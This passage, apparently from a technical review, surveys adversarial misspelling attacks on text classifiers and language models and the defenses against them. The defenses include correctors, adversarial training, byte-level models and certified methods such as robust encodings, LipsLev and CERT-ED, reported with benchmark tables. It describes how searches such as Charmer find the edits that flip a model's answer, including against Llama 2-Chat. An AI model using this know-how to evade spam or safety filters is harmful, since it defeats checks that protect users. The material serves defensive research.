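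Successful attacks needed only 1.3 edits on average with all restrictions lifted. Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that such correctors give a false impression of robustness. They acknowledge that the restrictions protect the meaning of each word, but argue that a sentence can keep its overall meaning even if one word loses its meaning. That argument is reasonable for film reviews, where other words usually express the same opinion, but less so for a sentence that depends on one name.

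Even under the original restrictions, the attack succeeded far more often than in 2019, when two edits lowered the best version's score from 88.3% to 68.0%, a success rate of about 23%. The larger number of edits explains part of the difference, but perhaps not all of it, since successful attacks used about two edits on average.

The 2019 percentages are weak evidence about current models. Large language models can recover many misspelled words on their own, so a separate recognizer has less to correct. A recognizer limited to 10,000 words could easily do more harm than good by replacing names, code and foreign words. None of these studies tested such a recognizer in front of a current model. Deliberately chosen edits are still a danger for models newer than BERT, as Charmer's attack on Llama 2-Chat showed.

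### Training the vectors to stay close

Another option is to leave the misspelling in the text and train its vector to lie near that of the intended word. Edizel and colleagues did this by adding a second goal to fastText's training:

total loss = (1 − α) × fastText loss + α × (|T| / |M|) × spelling loss

T is ordinary text, here 4.3 billion words from Wikipedia, and M is a list of 20 million pairs of a misspelling and its correct word. The factor |T| / |M| is about 216 and keeps the much larger text from outweighing the pairs. The weight α sets how much spelling counts compared with meaning, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary fastText.

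For the pair "loral" and "local", the program adds the vectors of the letter sequences in "loral". The spelling loss falls when this sum points more toward the vector of "local" and less toward the vectors of randomly chosen words. Training therefore shifts the vectors of sequences such as "ora" and "ral" toward that of "local". Since "coral" contains the same sequences, its vector moves too.

This sharing may explain the method's main drawback, which is that the new vectors did worse than fastText's on questions about meaning, such as "Athens is to Greece as Berlin is to what?" They did better on questions about word forms, such as "cat is to cats as banana is to what?" When half of each question was misspelled, they did better than fastText's on both kinds, provided α was small for the questions about meaning.

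Edizel and colleagues' tagging experiment shows how much the closer vectors help with an actual task. These are F1 scores, with α = 0.05 for the new vectors:

| Text used to train the tagger | Vectors | Correct test text | Every word misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | fastText | 94.3 | 30.5 |
| Correct | New vectors | 94.3 | 28.5 |
| 10% of words misspelled | fastText | 94.1 | 65.7 |
| 10% of words misspelled | New vectors | 93.9 | 68.9 |

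Misspelling a tenth of the tagger's training text raised its score on misspelled words by 35 points and hardly affected its score on correct ones. Adding the new vectors raised the score on misspelled words by about three more points. When the tagger had trained only on correct text, the new vectors helped by at most two points, and only with an α so high that the score on correct text fell to 90.9. For this task, training the tagger on misspellings worked much better than moving their vectors closer to those of the correct words.

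Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Character-Level Word Embedding and Adversarial Stability Training to Defend Adversarial Text*, tested the same two ideas inside one classifier. A character CNN or a recurrent network builds each word's vector from its letters. During training, a program makes a random edit in every word of every sentence, and the network minimizes three losses together:

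total loss = loss on the original text + α × loss on the misspelled text + β × squared distance between the vectors of each word and its misspelling

They enabled each part separately in a version that uses a character CNN to sort AG News stories by topic. The attack ranked words by the size of the gradient and made random edits to the most important ones, up to an edit distance of 30. They also replaced words with real misspellings from published lists.

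| Classifier | Original text | Attacked text | Real misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-word lookup | 92.2% | 53.4% | 82.5% |
| Character CNN | 92.0% | 71.0% | 87.9% |
| Character CNN, distance loss | 91.7% | 76.0% | 88.3% |
| Character CNN, misspelled text | 91.9% | 84.4% | 89.4% |
| Character CNN, both | 92.2% | 84.3% | 89.5% |

Training with the distance loss, which pulls the vectors together, raised accuracy under attack by 5 points. Training on misspelled text raised it by 13, and adding the distance loss didn't raise it further. This agrees with the tagging result, but it doesn't prove that distance is unimportant. Training on misspelled text also adjusts the character CNN, which may have moved the vectors closer together without a separate loss, but Liu and colleagues didn't report the distances.

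The character CNN also withstood this attack much better than whole-word lookup, the reverse of what Pruthi and colleagues found for classifiers that read characters. The results differ because the attacker here chose which words to damage but edited them at random, so it couldn't exploit the larger number of distinct inputs that misspellings can create for a character model.

Across five text collections, the best version of Liu and colleagues' classifier lost 6.8% of its accuracy under attack, while a whole-word classifier reading text corrected by the 10,000-word recognizer lost 14.6%. With real misspellings, the losses were 5.2% and 13.8%. The recognizer had trained on single edits, whereas people's misspellings can be several edits away from the correct word. On correctly spelled text, the best version trailed whole-word lookup most on the smallest collection, which had 6,920 training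 sentences, scoring 74.9% against 81.2%. On the four larger collections, it was at most 1.5 points behind and sometimes ahead.

### Random and chosen edits in training

Liu and colleagues reported gains from training on misspelled text, while training BERT on random edits lowered its accuracy under a one-edit attack from 45.8% to 41.0%. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the attacker against BERT tried every edit, and Pruthi and colleagues found that what the model learned from misspelled training words didn't carry over to new words. HotFlip's adversarial training showed the same weakness of random edits.

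Training against a strong search works better. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2, using Charmer to search for the most harmful single edit in each training text and penalizing the model when that edit changed its output. The success rate of a one-edit attack fell from 64.0% to 20.3%, even though the attack had none of the restrictions that had protected the recognizer. Accuracy on unaltered text also fell, from 92.4% to 87.2%. Overall, the share of all texts the model classified correctly under attack rose from about 33% to 69%.

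This protection didn't extend to other kinds of attack. Replacing whole words still succeeded on 95% of the texts. Training against word replacements instead made the one-edit attack succeed slightly more often than it did against ordinary BERT, and lowered accuracy on unaltered text to 80.9%.

A model can also become more tolerant of typos without learning to recognize the intended words. Tao and colleagues measured how far a model's output probabilities moved when they altered 10% of the characters. Training on character noise lowered the shift from 0.30 to 0.17, and so did training on noise that affected whole words. The model probably learned to depend less on any single word, which would help whether a word is misspelled or missing.

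### Models that read bytes

If a tokenizer breaks a misspelled word into unrelated pieces, removing the tokenizer might seem to solve the problem. *ByT5* (2021) describes a language model that reads text as bytes, where each unaccented English letter is one byte. "Local" and "loral" then share four of their five input units. The researchers compared it with mT5, a model with a tokenizer and the same number of parameters, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On clean text, mT5 scored 81.1% and ByT5 79.7%. The table gives the points each model lost:

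| Noise | mT5, noise only in the test | ByT5, noise only in the test | mT5, noise in training too | ByT5, noise in training too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of characters deleted | 18.3 | 11.4 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| Characters repeated | 12.3 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| Random capitals | 19.2 | 5.9 | 25.7 | 1.5 |

ByT5 lost less in every case, but its advantage on deletions shrank from 6.9 points to 2.0 once both models had trained on the noise. Its advantage remained largest for random capitals, which change the bytes but leave the spelling intact.

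Reading single bytes is slow because the sequences are much longer. The smaller ByT5 models handled this sentence task six to seven times more slowly than mT5. Newer designs therefore group bytes into longer units inside the model. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) uses a small model to predict the next byte and starts a new group where the prediction is uncertain. H-Net, from *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), learns where to place the boundaries during its main training. The researchers tested both on HellaSwag. The last two columns correct for guessing, as in the previous section:

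| Model | Clean | 10% of characters deleted | Random capitals | Share lost, deletions | Share lost, capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, same data as the byte model | 79.1% | 53.8% | 55.3% | 47% | 44% |
| Byte Latent Transformer | 80.6% | 58.2% | 65.7% | 40% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1, 16 times the data | 80.7% | 57.3% | 65.0% | 42% | 28% |
| Model with GPT-2's tokenizer | 58.0% | 30.7% | 28.0% | 83% | 91% |
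| H-Net, same data and computation | 62.2% | 34.7% | 44.1% | 74% | 49% |

Both byte models handled random capitals much better but missing letters only somewhat better. A tokenizer may have no token for "lOcAL" and break it into fragments, while a byte model can learn once that "A" and "a" are the same letter, but no similar rule restores a deleted letter. The comparison with Llama 3.1 also shows that a model with a tokenizer can be nearly as robust if it is trained on more text.

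The Byte Latent Transformer clearly has access to the letters. It scored 99.9% on a spelling test, while Llama 3 trained on the same data scored 1.1%. Yet deletions still lowered the Byte Latent Transformer's HellaSwag score by 22 points. A model can have every letter of "loral" and still not recognize that the writer meant "local", which was also the character CNN's problem. The Byte Latent Transformer even has some of fastText's features, since it adds vectors for sequences of three to eight bytes to its input. A single wrong letter can change up to 33 of those sequences.

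Byte input has a smaller advantage, or none, in tests with more realistic errors. Altıntaş and colleagues trained a byte model that did no better than average on English typos, and Shravan's letter-based vectors helped only a little in a model that still used GPT-2's tokenizer.

Speed remains a concern for byte models, and *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (2026) is a recent attempt to improve it. Byte models need not lose accuracy on clean text, as the HellaSwag scores show. Bits per byte, which researchers often use to compare how well byte and token models predict text, isn't a neutral measure, as Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*. An untrained model that gives all 256 bytes the same probability scores 8 bits per byte. One that does the same with GPT-2's 50,257 tokens scores 15.6 bits per token, which is only 3.4 bits per byte at an average of 4.6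 bytes per token. Accuracy under noise is a better basis for comparison, because both untrained models would score near chance.

The tests of ByT5, the Byte Latent Transformer and H-Net used only random noise. An attacker who searches for the worst edit could do much more damage, as happened with the character-based classifiers of 2018 and 2019. The Charmer attack needs only a model's scores for the possible answers, so researchers could run it unchanged on these models.

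## Defenses that guarantee the answer under a bounded number of edits

A failed attack shows only that one search found no harmful edit. A better search may still find one, as Charmer did against the word recognizer.

If the attacker can make only one edit, a program can test every possible version of a text. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, did this with news stories that have up to 85,686 versions each, which took 15 to 29 seconds per story even with a very small network. The longest stories have several billion versions within two edits, so the researchers didn't test them all.

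A certificate is a proof that the model gives the same answer to every text within r edits of the one it received. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, describe certificates as sound but not complete. If the proof succeeds, r or fewer edits cannot change the answer, but the text may still be safe when the proof fails.

A certificate is useful even though the model sees only the text after the attack. Suppose a spam filter receives an altered email, and a certificate proves that the filter would give the same answer for every text within two edits of that email. If the spammer made at most two edits, the original email is one of those texts, so the edits didn't change the answer. When the answer can't be certified, the filter can pass the email to a person.

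### One code for words that share a typo

Jones and colleagues built their defense, robust encodings, for an attacker who may make one edit in every word but may not change its first or last letter. A program replaces each word with a code before the classifier reads the text. If a word and all its allowed misspellings have the same code, the classifier receives the same input whichever misspelling the attacker picks.

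Different words can share a typo. Adding a "u" to "at" gives "aut", and so does dropping the "n" from "aunt". The program can give "aut" only one code, so it must either treat "at" and "aunt" as the same word or let a typo change the code for one of them.

Jones and colleagues illustrate this with "at", "aunt", "abet", "abrupt" and "about". Under their rules, these pairs have typos in common:

| Pair | A typo they share |
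|---|---|
| at, aunt | aut |
| at, abet | aet |
| aunt, abet | abnt |
| abet, about | abot |
| about, abrupt | abrut |

If two words with different codes can be misspelled the same way, the program gives that misspelling the code of the more common word. An attacker can then change the rarer word's code by misspelling it that way.

Stability measures how few codes an attacker can produce from each word, and fidelity measures how well the codes distinguish different words. If all five words share one code, stability is perfect, but the classifier cannot tell "aunt" from "about". Separate codes for each word make fidelity perfect but let an attacker change the codes of "aunt", "abrupt" and "abet".

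To find a compromise, Jones and colleagues give each grouping a score:

stability = −(average number of codes an attacker can produce from a word)

fidelity = −(chance that two words drawn from the same group differ)

score = γ × fidelity + (1 − γ) × stability

Common words count for more in both measures. (The original formula for fidelity uses distances between vectors but gives the same number.) Suppose "at" makes up 60% of the occurrences of these five words, "about" 30%, "aunt" 6%, "abrupt" 3% and "abet" 1%. With γ = 0.3, the value used in the experiments, three possible groupings compare as follows:

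| Grouping | Codes for at, about, aunt, abrupt, abet | Stability | Fidelity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every word alone | 1, 1, 2, 2, 4 | −1.12 | 0 | −0.78 |
| at + aunt; about + abrupt; abet | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 | −1.02 | −0.16 | −0.76 |
| All together | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | −1.00 | −0.55 | −0.86 |

The middle grouping has the best score. It leaves only "abet" exposed, which hardly matters because the word is so rare.

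For their experiments, Jones and colleagues grouped 100,000 common English words and used the most common word of each group as its code. With the middle grouping above, "my aunt was abrupt" would become "my at was about", leaving aside what happens to "my" and "was". They then trained BERT on text in this form. They also tried a strict version that puts any two words with a common typo in the same group. These are average accuracies over six standard language tasks:

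| System | No attack | Simple attack | Every allowed edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | at most 6.6% |
| BERT trained on random misspellings | 83.1% | 12.2% | at most 12.2% |
| Word recognizer and BERT | 78.2% | 35.3% | at most 35.3% |
| Strict groups and BERT | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Balanced groups and BERT | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The robust accuracy of 71.3% is exact, even though the number of allowed versions is enormous. Most of the test texts have fewer than nine possible encodings, and 66% of the film reviews have only one, so a program can test every encoding.

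The balanced version's accuracy on unaltered text was 10.1 points below BERT's, but only 2.1 points below the word recognizer's. The loss was greater on some tasks. On RTE, which has two possible answers, robust accuracy was 49.8%, no better than guessing. On film reviews, robust accuracy was 80.7% with an edit allowed in every word, compared with 75.0% for the word recognizer against a single edit.

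The strict version's average robust accuracy rose to 81.4% when the attacker could only shuffle a word's inner letters. This is probably because two words then share a misspelling only if they are anagrams with the same first and last letters, such as "trail" and "trial", so the groups can be much smaller.

None of these guarantees covers "kocal" for "local", because the rules bar changes to the first letter. Jones and colleagues could allow such edits, but many more words would then share typos, and the resulting larger groups would lower fidelity.

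### A bound on the change per edit

LipsLev, the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, allows edits anywhere in the text but limits their total number. It relies on a Lipschitz constant, which here is a limit on how much one edit can change the margin. If g(x) is the margin for text x, the constant G must satisfy

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ G × (edit distance between x and x′)

for every pair of texts. Suppose G is 1.2 and a story has a margin of 3.1. After one edit the margin is at least 1.9, and after two it is at least 0.7. After three it could be −0.5, which would mean a wrong answer. The certified radius is the number of edits that the margin is sure to survive:

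certified radius = g(x) / G, rounded down

In the example, 3.1/1.2 is 2.58, so the radius is 2. With more than two classes, the program calculates the radius for each wrong class and takes the smallest.

The classifier is a character CNN that adds up its filter outputs over all positions instead of keeping the largest. Its constant is a product of three numbers:

G = (largest shift in the letter vectors) × (filter strength) × (difference between class weights)

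Replacing a letter shifts its vector by the distance between the old and new vectors, while inserting or deleting a letter adds or removes a whole vector. The first number is the largest shift that any of these edits can cause. The second, filter strength, limits how much that shift can change the filter outputs, counting every window that contains the letter. The third limits how much those outputs can change the margin between two classes. If the three numbers are 2, 1.5 and 0.4, their product G is 1.2.

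As with the averaging classifier, a small enough shift in the vectors can't change the answer, but a larger shift may not make the answer wrong. The product is for the worst case, where an edit does the most harm possible at every step, so most edits change the margin by much less than G.

After ordinary training, G is too large to be useful. One network classified 87.2% of film reviews correctly, but its G was 129 and none of its answers were certified. LipsLev therefore divides each layer's output by that layer's constant during training, which keeps G at 1 or below. On the same reviews, this lowered accuracy to 66.6%, and only 7.2% of the answers were both correct and certified.

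LipsLev did better on AG News:

| Measure | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered stories | 74.80% | 74.80% |
| Accuracy under the Charmer attack | 62.20% | 46.47% |
| Exact robust accuracy, by testing every version | 62.07% | not measured |
| Verified accuracy with LipsLev | 38.80% | 13.93% |

For one edit, Charmer's result is almost exactly the true robust accuracy, while LipsLev's is 23 points too low. For two edits, the true robust accuracy is between 13.93% and 46.47%. But LipsLev checked a story in about a hundredth of a second, compared with 29 seconds for testing every possible single edit.

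Verified accuracy can be misleading on its own, because edits never change the answer of a classifier that ignores the text. A classifier that always gave the more common answer on the film reviews would have a verified accuracy of 55.7% for any number of edits. On AG News, which has four equally common topics, one that always chose the same topic would score about 25%, well above LipsLev's 13.93% for two edits.

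Ordinary accuracy is also much lower than the 92% or so that the character CNNs in earlier sections reached on AG News. Longer texts were easier to certify, probably because one letter matters less in them. On long news articles, verified accuracy reached 91.33% for one edit and 75.33% for two, but that test had only 50 articles.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues give several reasons why LipsLev doesn't yet work for transformers, the type of network behind BERT and current chat models. Transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant unless researchers modify them. Most also use a tokenizer, so a proof would have to limit how much one edit can change the tokens.

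### A vote over thinned copies

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by treating the model as a black box. It makes thousands of copies of a text and deletes each word in each copy with a fixed probability, such as 90%. The model classifies every copy, and CERT-ED returns the most common answer.

Suppose an attacker has replaced r words. All r replacements disappear from a copy with probability p^r. Such a copy contains only original words, so it could equally have come from the unaltered text and gets the same vote. The attack can therefore influence at most a share 1 − p^r of the votes. In the worst case, all of these move from the leading answer to the runner-up, so the answer is safe as long as

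lead in vote share > 2 × (1 − p^r)

For example, suppose p is 0.9 and the top two answers have 95% and 3% of the votes, a lead of 0.92. Replacing five words can reduce this lead by at most 2 × (1 − 0.9⁵) = 0.82, so the answer cannot change. Replacing six can reduce it by up to 0.94, which might be enough to change the answer, so the certified radius is 5. The same radius covers inserted and deleted words, because replacements are the worst case in the proof.

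A higher deletion rate removes the attacker's words more often, but it also leaves the model less to read. This is the tradeoff for AG News, whose stories have about 38 words:

| Deletion rate | Words left, on average | Largest possible radius | Accuracy without attack | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19 | 0 | 94.8% | 0 |
| 80% | 8 | 3 | 93.3% | 2 |
| 90% | 4 | 6 | 91.7% | 3 |
| 95% | 2 | 13 | 87.8% | 3 |
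| 99% | 0.4 | 68 | 25.1% | 0 |

The model is RoBERTa, trained on thinned texts. The vote was still correct for 91.7% of stories when the average copy contained only four words, which shows that a few words are often enough to identify a news story's topic. At a 99% deletion rate, most copies are empty, and accuracy falls to the level of guessing.

Longer texts allow larger radii, but the task matters too:

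| Texts | Average words | Deletion rate | Ordinary RoBERTa | CERT-ED | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Emails (spam or not) | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

The film reviews and emails are about equally long, but the reviews lose more accuracy and have a much smaller radius. Huang and colleagues suggest that sentiment can depend on a single word, such as "not", which most copies will lack.

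These radii are measured in words, not characters, so one edit covers any misspelling of a word, including a wrong first letter or several typos. Splitting "local" into "lo cal" counts as two edits, a replacement and an insertion. Huang and colleagues note that the method could also delete single characters, but they didn't test this. A text missing 80% of its letters would probably be much harder to classify than one missing 80% of its words.

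The vote needs a lot of computation. The program uses 1,000 copies to choose the answer and 4,000 more to estimate the vote shares, and this took 2.4 to 5.8 seconds per text. Because the program estimates the shares from a sample, the certificate holds with 95% confidence rather than certainty.

The vote also helps against attackers who edit more words than the certificate covers. When Huang and colleagues attacked 1,000 AG News stories with DeepWordBug, accuracy was 56.9% with the vote and 43.5% without it. On emails, it was 94.3% with the vote and 80.2% without it. Only the certified part of this protection is guaranteed to hold against a stronger attack.

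### Comparing the guarantees

| | Robust encodings | LipsLev | CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits covered | One inside every word | One or two characters anywhere | Any change to a few words |
| Model tested | BERT | Character CNN with one filter layer | RoBERTa |
| Strength of the guarantee | Certain | Certain | 95% confidence |
| Accuracy lost on unaltered text | 10 points on average | About 17 points on AG News | 0.2 to 5.2 points |
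| Model runs per text | Usually fewer than nine | One | 5,000 |

The percentages don't give a simple ranking, because each method covers edits that another doesn't. Robust encodings cover a typo inside each of ten words, which exceeds the limits of LipsLev and usually those of CERT-ED. CERT-ED covers a change to the first letter of a single word, which robust encodings don't. LipsLev counts a swap of two letters as two edits, so a radius of 1 doesn't cover "lcoal" for "local".

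For a spam filter that can take a few seconds on each email, CERT-ED looks like the best choice, since it lowered accuracy on emails by only 0.2 points. But its guarantee does not cover a spammer who misspells twenty words.

Recent work has mainly tried to improve the voting method. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) vary the deletion rate with the length of the text, because long texts can lose a larger share of their words. They report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That corresponds to roughly four or five more word edits, because each additional edit multiplies the number of covered texts by about a million or more.

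Running a large language model thousands of times for every answer would take a lot of computation. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace most of these runs with a quick check, which they adjust in advance on a sample of typical inputs. In a test on photographs, this cut the runs per image from 2,000 to 51, but the share of certified images also fell from 70% to 56%. They also intend the method for language models.

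Their guarantee is weaker than a certificate for each input because it holds only on average. With the setting in this test, at most 5% of future inputs should pass the check even though an attacker has changed the answer. The guarantee also assumes that the inputs, before any edits, resemble the sample. A spammer who can choose which emails to send may look for the kind on which the check fails.

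*CluCERT* (2025) attempts to certify large language models using similar random changes. All these voting methods need a fixed set of possible answers. A chat model may word a paragraph differently for each altered copy of the input, so someone must first decide which paragraphs count as the same answer.

### When the answer should change

A certificate proves that the answer stays the same, even when an edit changes the meaning and the answer should change. Deleting the "t" turns "an immortal film" into "an immoral film". If the first is praise and the second is criticism, a classifier with a certified radius of 1 for either phrase must get one of them wrong. The strict version of robust encodings has this problem by design, because it gives both words the same code.

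The problem is more serious when the edits can change whole words. A CERT-ED certificate for one edit to "I did not like this film" would also cover "I did like this film". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a few edits can change the meaning in some tasks, especially sentiment analysis, while detecting fake news usually depends on more of the text. A large radius is therefore desirable for a long news article but may be a defect for a short review.

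Models without a certificate can also be too stable. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) tests six leading models of the time on programming tasks. When the researchers deleted 90% of the tokens in the task descriptions, about 85% of the programs still passed the original tests, which the researchers take as evidence that the models fell back on memorized solutions. When a small edit reversed a condition or changed a unit, so that the task required a different program, fewer than half of the models adapted.
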